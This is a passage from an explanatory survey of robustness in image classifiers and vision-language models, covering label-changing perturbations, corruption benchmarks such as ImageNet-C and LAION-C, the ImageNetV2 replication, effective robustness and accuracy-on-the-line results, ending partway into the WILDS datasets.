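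A network can miss a change that matters even when its robustness has been mathematically proven. Other researchers had built an MNIST network and proved that it kept the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct about the network's output, but it doesn't establish that the original label is still right.

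Ordinary test accuracy gives no warning, because MNIST digits are centred, upright and clean, and altered digits like these hardly ever occur among them.

The conflict disappears in principle if the radius r is small enough. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, consider data in which images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Any change smaller than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and stable within r. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

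But these are distances between images in the dataset, and a much smaller alteration may change the label people give an image. The judges relabelled at least 14 of 100 MNIST digits altered within a budget of 0.3, even though that is less than half the corresponding gap of 0.737. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that some images altered within the standard CIFAR-10 budget also fool people, although its human study had only three participants. Training with a small budget may not prevent the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing alterations of 0.3 and above.

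The other remedy is to measure similarity better. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 16/255, which are large enough that some altered frogs start to look like deer. Doubling the allowed change in standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%, so they alternated between two kinds of training image instead. For the first kind, they searched for changes that raised the loss but kept the image similar under LPIPS, a measure that compares a trained network's internal responses to two images. For the second kind, where the class might really have changed, they trained towards a mixture of the network's outputs for the original and for a strongly altered version, rather than towards the original label. Their networks resisted attacks better than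 those from earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255.

Tramèr and colleagues prove, however, that finding a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one example per class would be enough to label every image correctly.

Developers can also train on label-changing images directly, as Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) did in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Their MNIST results show a compromise:

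| Training | Unaltered digits | Small perturbations (budget 0.3) | Label-changing alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Small perturbations only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining required correct labels. Rauter and colleagues found that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm often mislabelled the images it produced, so they asked ten people to label 500 of them. When they retrained the ordinary network with the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

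The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for directions in which an image can change without affecting the network's confidence. The linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, 4), has one such direction. Moving from (2, 1) to (6, −2) follows it and leaves the score at 5. A network with 150,528 inputs has a vast number of such directions. The researchers moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, using only these directions and small corrections. The result looked like a terrier, but ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it was a goose.

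They then measured confidence in the original class across blends of a photograph and two such blind spots. Adversarial training raised average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, which suggests greater invariance, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, which has a different design. The claim that adversarial training does harm is therefore well supported for MNIST at large perturbation budgets, but uncertain for photographs at the usual small ones.

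### Vision-language models that miss visible differences

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words, can miss a change even when no attacker chose it and no norm limits its size. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as a puma with a fifth leg. The models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" with 100% accuracy on the original pictures and 25% on the altered ones. When asked to count, they were right 17% of the time, and about three quarters of their answers matched what is normal for the subject.

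Standard benchmarks can hide this weakness. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan (2026) removed a large share of the image tokens (the pieces into which a model divides a picture), and several open models scored only very slightly lower on a widely used benchmark.

Spot-the-difference tests measure the failure more directly. For *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one visual property of one element on web pages, such as the thickness of its text or the rounding of its corners. They showed 13 models 3,900 pairs of screenshots with one change and 500 identical pairs, and asked for any differences. The table compares the best result from each of four developers with the result of always giving the same answer.

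| Model | Changes found | Identical pairs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 87.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 99.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 99.6% | 38.3% |
| Always "no difference" | 0% | 100% | 11.4% |

The weakest model, InternVL3.5, came close to the constant classifier. It recognised every identical pair but found only 4.2% of the changes. Some of the changes are so slight that many people would probably miss them too, and no model found more than 23% of the hardest third. But the number of altered pixels did not predict which kinds of change the models found. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87% of changes to a row's alignment, while no model found more than 27% of changes to a colour gradient. These results date from May 2026, and newer flagship models may do better.

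Scores also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of images. The images always differed, so "no difference", one of the four options, was always wrong. On changes to noise, texture, lighting and overall colour, Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8%, Kimi K3 82.8% and Grok 4.3 40.7%. On noise alone, Grok 4.3 scored 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Three small open models chose "no difference" on 51% to 81% of these questions. A program that checks edited pictures has to report noise that a photo classifier should ignore.

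Kimi K2.5 does much better here than on DiffSpot, where it found 36.4% of the changes. The images and the types of change differ, but the format probably helps too. The model gets a list of possible changes to look for, and the test has no identical pairs on which it could lose points for a false alarm.

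## How do networks cope with noise, blur and other degraded images?

A photograph taken in fog or with an unsteady hand still shows the same object, so a classifier should give it the same label. Such a degradation is called a *corruption* if no attacker chose it. Because corruptions are not chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, tests usually measure average accuracy rather than accuracy under the worst change.

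### How ImageNet-C works

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 simulated corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation photographs.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; impulse noise, as from bit errors |
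| Blur | Poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, changed brightness |
| Digital | Changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the scores would then overstate how well a network handles unfamiliar ones.

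Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)],

where E(c,s) is the network's error rate at severity s and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

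Suppose a network's error rates at the five levels of fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, which add up to 250. AlexNet's add up to 409.5 (an average of 81.9%), so the network's corruption error for fog is 250/409.5, or 61%. Suppose the network's error rates for brightness add up to 130. AlexNet's add up to 282.5, so the corruption error for brightness is 130/282.5, or 46%. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be the average of 61% and 46%, or about 54%.

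Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but it also gives the easy ones extra weight. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise and 56.5% of images with changed brightness. An extra percentage point of error on brightness therefore raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise.

A network can also improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is much better than AlexNet's, but its error on clean images is also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by about 47 points and AlexNet's by 45. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which compares how much corruption raises each network's error. ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. The comparison is a little unfair to ResNet-50 because AlexNet had less accuracy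 to lose, but it suggests that the newer network was no better at coping with corruption itself.

Very mild changes also altered networks' answers. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image gradually changed size, ResNet-18 switched its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

### What the average hides

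Two networks can have the same mCE even if one of them is useless in fog. For example, a network with a corruption error of 64% on every corruption has an mCE of 64%, and so does a network with 60% on fourteen corruptions and 120% on fog. In fog, the first network misclassifies about 52% of images and the second about 98%.

The average also weights all 15 corruptions equally, even though some are irrelevant to a given use, such as snow for a camera in a warehouse. Some of the corruptions are near-duplicates. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the choice of corruptions strongly affects the estimate, because robustness to one is often correlated with robustness to another. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, so a method that helps only against noise may improve three of the 15 results in the average. Adversarial training helped with noise and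 blur but did harm in fog, so it could look good or bad depending on which corruptions are included.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found the same problem in current vision-language models. It tested 11 open-weight models on questions about images, using 49 kinds of alteration and 133 settings in all. Because some questions can be answered without the image, it reported the accuracy lost to each alteration as a share of the accuracy the model had gained from having the image.

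On the MMBench benchmark, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of questions correctly with the image and 43% without it, a gain of 47.7 points. The alterations removed an average of 3.5% of this gain, or about 1.7 points of accuracy. The worst setting lowered accuracy by 29.4 points. Across the models, elastic stretching and enlarging the image by resampling did the most damage.

How bad an image looks to a person poorly predicted how much it lowered the models' scores. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest severity. Some of that drop may not be error, since a flip can change the right answer to a question about position. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models' image encoders, which cut pictures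 into small patches, depend on the fine arrangement of pixels within each patch, but they did not test this directly.

### How scores rose, and why they came to mean less

Some early gains on ImageNet-C came from larger networks, with a ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2%. Others came from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Repainting training photographs in the style of artworks, which made texture a less reliable cue, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. But running a noise-removal program on every image raised the mCE to 82.1%, probably because the program also erased fine detail from images that had no noise.

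Augmentation helped with a narrower range of corruptions than it seemed to. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mintun and colleagues showing that successful augmentations worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in the test. A developer could follow the rule against training on ImageNet-C and still train on similar corruptions.

Training on images from the web has made it much harder to test how well networks handle unfamiliar corruptions. ImageNet is curated, and heavy noise and blur are rare in it. LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, includes blurred, foggy, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Models trained on such data keep an average accuracy near or above 60% on ImageNet-C even as the corruptions become more severe. Li and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether these models have become better at handling unfamiliar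 images or saw the test's corruptions during training.

The gains are still useful, because a model trained on blurry photographs helps someone who has a blurry photograph. But a good ImageNet-C score is no longer much evidence about how the model will handle a degradation missing from its training data.

Training on degraded images can reduce accuracy. *Robust-GCD* (2026) studies a method that sorts unlabelled images into known and new categories. When a quarter of the images were heavily corrupted, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 37.6 points across five datasets, and the method sorted even the clean images less accurately.

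### LAION-C

Li and colleagues wanted a test that would be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. They took 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as "bird", "chair" and "tool", and applied six artificial distortions at five intensities, producing 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

They checked in three ways whether LAION-C really is more novel than ImageNet-C:

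- **Searching the training data.** They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images.
- **Comparing difficulty.** On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the models' scores levelled off at a high value. On LAION-C, they were lower and varied much more.
- **Measuring distance.** They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections inside a trained network. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C.

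None of these checks is conclusive. The search covered only the old corruptions, and images resembling the new ones, such as photo mosaics and "glitch art", do exist online. A test can also be hard for reasons other than novelty, such as distortions that leave nothing to recognise. Together, though, the checks are good evidence that the new distortions are rarer in web data than the old ones.

To test whether the images could still be recognised, Li and colleagues trained one large model on 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the hardest distortion and from 51.2% to 93.6% on another. Most of the images therefore contain enough information to identify the class, though perhaps not information a person would use.

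Nineteen students also classified 600 images each in a darkened room, for 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They received a small bonus for good results. The practice round used different distortions, so the students could not get used to the test distortions beforehand.

The table gives average accuracy over the five intensities. Guessing would score about 6%. The "best model" is the best of the 18 whose scores Li and colleagues list by distortion.

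| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mosaic**: other photographs of matching colour replace each tile | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| **Glitched**: strips of the image and its colours slide sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| **Vertical lines**: short bent lines redraw the image | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| **Geometric shapes**: circles, squares and stars cover the object | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
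| **Stickers**: small patches of other photographs cover the object | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| **Luminance checkerboard**: squares become alternately lighter and darker | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. People were far ahead only a few years earlier. Older networks still do badly here, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. These two models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

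The models' overall lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best people average 64.0%, and the strongest single model, EVA-02, averages 63.3%. People also beat every model at the highest intensity of vertical lines.

The large leads may partly reflect a different way of solving the task. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify the class from the bits of background still visible, a shortcut that could fail if the object appeared somewhere unusual. People and models also tended to make mistakes on different images. When GPT-4o erred on this distortion, it often named what was on the stickers.

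The human figures are also limited, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. About six people therefore judged each distortion, and the "best person" in the bottom row is an average over different people. The students might have done better with more time or some practice. The experiment supports the claim that the best models equal people at recognising strange images quickly, but it doesn't show that they see as reliably as people do in general.

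ImageNet-C still has some use. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on it, its rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66, so in roughly five out of six pairs of models, the one that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C.

### Do artificial distortions tell us about real cameras?

LAION-C includes mosaics made from other photographs, which no camera produces, so a developer might reasonably question its relevance to a product. A similar objection applies to ImageNet-C because it alters finished digital photographs, while much of the damage in a real camera happens earlier. For example, if too little light reaches the sensor, later processing cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

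To capture the changes a real camera introduces, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off, varying the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed and the aperture. Standard digital augmentations did not cover the changes that appeared in the resulting 202,000 photographs. Training on both real camera variation and digital alterations improved results on this test and on ImageNet-C, so the two kinds of change overlap only partly.

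Photographs of a screen also differ from photographs of ordinary scenes. A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), used printed pictures under six kinds of lighting and adjusted the camera settings instead of the network. The system takes several shots with different settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. This raised accuracy by up to 47.58%, and the settings that worked best for a network were often not the ones that produced the best-looking images for people. The method relies on the network being less confident when it is wrong, which is not always the case.

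Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are unrealistic, but argue that any realistic corruption is probably already in the training data, so only an artificial one can test how a model responds to something unforeseen. This is a good reason to run such a test, but their argument assumes that a model that copes with mosaics will also cope with, say, a cracked lens, and the LAION-C results cannot confirm that. A developer who knows which camera a product will use learns more from photographs taken with that camera in bad conditions. Artificial distortions are useful afterwards, to check how the model handles problems the developer didn't anticipate.

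The difference matters most in driving and medicine. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) point to faulty sensors and bad weather as hazards for vehicles, and to differences in equipment and imaging protocols for medical scans. A network's accuracy on distorted pictures of birds and chairs does not measure how often it would fail in either field.

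### Damaged scientific figures

One illegible symbol in a chemical diagram can change the answer to a question about it, whereas a dog in a blurred photograph is still easy to recognise. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) gave seven vision-language models multiple-choice questions about figures from chemistry and mathematics. They blurred the figures, lowered the contrast, rotated them by up to 20 degrees or cropped them towards the centre, each at four levels. In a separate test, they removed more and more of each figure from one side. The table shows accuracy on school-level chemistry questions from the ScienceQA dataset.

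| Model | Intact figures | Corrupted figures | Part removed from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7% | 73.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |

The corruptions lowered most models' scores by only a few points, while removing part of the figure did far more damage. InternVL2.5-8B lost about one point with the corruptions and 42 with part of the figure removed. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the missing part may have contained the answer, but a model used in a laboratory should then report that too little of the figure is visible. In one example, a model produced fluent reasoning about molecules that were no longer fully visible and chose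 the wrong option. ChemVLM-8B, which specialises in chemistry, was no more robust than the general models.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B had exactly the same accuracy on intact and corrupted figures, both here and on the mathematics questions. Its accuracy was low, so the most likely explanation is that the figures had little influence on its answers.

Some of the other results look unreliable. On a harder set of chemistry questions from an Indian entrance exam, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with intact figures and 13.6% with partly removed ones. Rehman and Shafique got the same 0% in repeated runs and reject a software error as the cause, but they don't explain the result. A fault in how they posed the questions or read the answers seems more likely than a complete inability to do chemistry. The intact scores on that exam are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the set has only 46 questions and each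 answer is worth more than two percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's apparent improvement there under corruption, from 13.0% to 17.8%, amounts to about two questions.

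## How well do networks do on data from a new source?

Accuracy falls on photographs from a different source than the training data, including clean, sharp ones without the damage caused by fog or sensor noise. It falls even when the people collecting the new photographs try to match the original source.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the high scores might partly have reflected familiarity with those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure:

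1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, with similar queries and for photographs uploaded in about the same period.
2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that contained a given class, such as "goldfish". At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.
3. They mixed original ImageNet photographs into the grids to measure how often workers selected those.
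4. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, and they removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Accuracy on the new set, ImageNetV2, was about 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points.

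### Why accuracy fell

Chance cannot explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is only about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. If it were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest history of tuning to build on. In fact they lost slightly less. The accuracies lay close to a straight line,

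new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each extra point on the old test set brought about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues accept that tuning might still have cost every network the same amount.

They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and changed only the rule for choosing images.

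| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A small change in the rule therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, although all three sets had gone through the same check for wrong labels. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but it was harder.

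Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. They compare it to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 lands heads every time and appears to match the trick coins perfectly, but it still lands heads only half the time on later flips.

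An image's selection frequency is noisy when measured with only ten workers. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, so a new image with a high measured frequency had often scored well by chance. ImageNet's images had already been selected for quality, so chance contributed less to their high frequencies. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points in their comparison remained unexplained.

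Both teams attribute the drop to harder images, but the correction makes it much weaker evidence that networks fail whenever someone else collects the data. Some of the drop may still be due to the networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both test sets.

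### Three collections with larger differences

*ObjectNet* contains photographs of objects in varied scenes and from unusual viewpoints. It has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

*ImageNet-R* contains 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes, but they are renditions, such as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys, instead of photographs. Classes are harder to tell apart inside a network on these images. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how much the strongest connections inside three classifiers differ between classes. This separation was 66% to 83% lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet.

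*ImageNet-A* contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, although people recognise about 90% of them. Because the photographs were chosen this way, the set is hard mainly for networks similar to that ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. When Swag, a language test filtered in the same way, was released, the best model scored 59%. Only two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%, slightly above a human expert's 85%.

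### Effective robustness

Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on images from a new source, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first. As with the mean corruption error, comparing only accuracy on the new images mixes robustness with general accuracy.

Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on the new data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

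ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of network f, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β is the trend among standard networks. If β is the ImageNetV2 line above, a network with 80% ordinary accuracy should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A network with 85% ordinary accuracy should score about 74.2%. If it scores 73%, its effective robustness is −1.2 points, even though it beats the first network on both test sets.

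A network can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than an ordinary one. In one test, Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames and counted a network's worst answer in each group. Adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the ordinary version, because adversarial training had lowered their baseline accuracy so much.

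Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including corruptions, adversarial attacks and unmodified images from new sources. Many methods improved accuracy on artificially altered images, but these gains hardly carried over to new photographs. Among non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

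The lack of transfer holds for ordinary photographs but not for every natural shift. On ImageNet-R, a dataset of renditions, a combination of two augmentation methods scored 11.2 points above the trend, and one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above it.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, though not reliably. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets, the best networks trained this way were only one or two points above the trend, and one trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. The number of images alone did not seem to matter. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

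### What image-text training changed

Since 2021, many vision models have learned from images and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to map an image and its caption to similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picking the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels.

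*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP as robust to natural distribution shifts, which fits the earlier finding that varied training data helps. But CLIP's effective robustness is hard to interpret, for the same reason as web-trained models' scores on ImageNet-C. Its training data probably included many cartoons and toys, so ImageNet-R may not be a new source for it.

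Jia and colleagues audited 22 vision-language models on three kinds of difficult image: ImageNet-A, photographs with a misleading word added (such as a cat labelled "dog"), and generated pictures of animals. For the generated pictures, an algorithm searched for prompts that cause mistakes. One prompt asked for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day.

SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type as CLIP, did best overall. CLIP scored only 38.25% on the generated animals, but these pictures are a poor guide to everyday accuracy because the algorithm chose the prompts to fool a classifier. More surprisingly, the "robust CLIP" models, which had extra adversarial training, did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A (34.17%) and on real photographs with misleading words (31.6%), although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was comparable. In these tests, training against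 small perturbations seems to have made models worse at recognising unaltered photographs from a difficult source.

The older test sets are now less demanding. The best ordinary ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison scores 91.0%. If the 2019 line still holds at that level, which nobody could check in 2019, that network would score about 81% on ImageNetV2, close to the best 2019 score on the original test set. The audit covers none of the leading general-purpose models of 2026, which may do better than SigLIP2.

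### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. The table shows R², the share of variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

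| Ordinary test data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from known cameras | Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |

Varying a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind changed its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, but the two accuracies still followed the same line. A developer who improves accuracy on ordinary data can therefore expect better accuracy on such shifted data too, though the gap between the two remains.

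The fit is best on a scale that stretches the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the discussion of noise and u and v are constants.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty t, each network has a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

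Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the old test set has mean difficulty 0 and variance 3, the denominator is 2. A network with skill 2 then scores Φ(1), or 84%, and one with skill 3 scores Φ(1.5), or 93%. On a new test set with mean difficulty 1 and the same variance, they score Φ(0.5), or 69%, and Φ(1), or 84%. The better network loses 9 points and the weaker one loses 15, so the ranking stays the same and the gap widens. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not explain why real images should behave this way. The model also assumes that the same images are hard for every network. If a new source brings images that some networks find hard and others find easy, the networks' accuracies can stop falling on the line.

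### When the line bends or reverses

Mislabelled training data can reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest. They flipped some of the training labels and gave the digits colours that partly matched the labels. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were flipped, the networks that did better on the ordinary test set also did better on the shifted one, but when many were flipped, those networks did worse on the shifted set.

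The same happened with satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks with 50% label noise. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the labels, the relationship stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels.

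To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features that have nothing to do with the class. The effects of these features largely cancel out on familiar data. If a new source shifts many of them in a harmful direction, their small effects add up, as in the linear classifier with many inputs, and the answer can flip. More data may not help, because at a fixed noise rate the number of wrong labels to memorise grows with the dataset. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common, because it had noise in half the labels, far more than a careful developer would accept.

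The relationship can also be curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets with a large and a small subgroup. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs formed the small subgroup. When they plotted each model's accuracy on one subgroup against its accuracy on the other, the points formed a crescent instead of a line. The crescent was more pronounced when the background predicted the label more strongly. Along part of the crescent, models that did better on the large subgroup did consistently worse on the small one.

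An average can hide a drop in performance on a small subgroup. For example, a new version of a model might improve from 90% to 94% on the large subgroup but fall from 60% to 50% on the small one.

| Share of the small subgroup in the test data | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in training | 87.0% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

If a developer tested on a new source where 20% of the examples came from the small subgroup, they would see both averages rise, as accuracy on the line predicts, even though accuracy for one group had fallen by ten points.

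### Moving to a new hospital

The WILDS collection contains ten datasets, each with a change of source that occurs in a real application. The table gives the scores of standard networks on five of them.

| Task | What is new | Training data include the tested source | Training data do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in photographs (F1 score, with rare species counting equally) | Camera | 47.0% | 31.0% |
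| Finding heads of wheat (accuracy) | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying the genetic treatment of cells (accuracy) | Laboratory batch | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Completing class and method names in code (accuracy) | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which networks still performed well on data from a new source, so the table shows how large such drops can be but not how often they happen.

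The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from 50 slides at five hospitals. The network predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Developers train it on data from three hospitals, use data from a fourth to choose between versions, and test it on data from the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and earlier studies of similar data suggest that staining is the main source of the variation.

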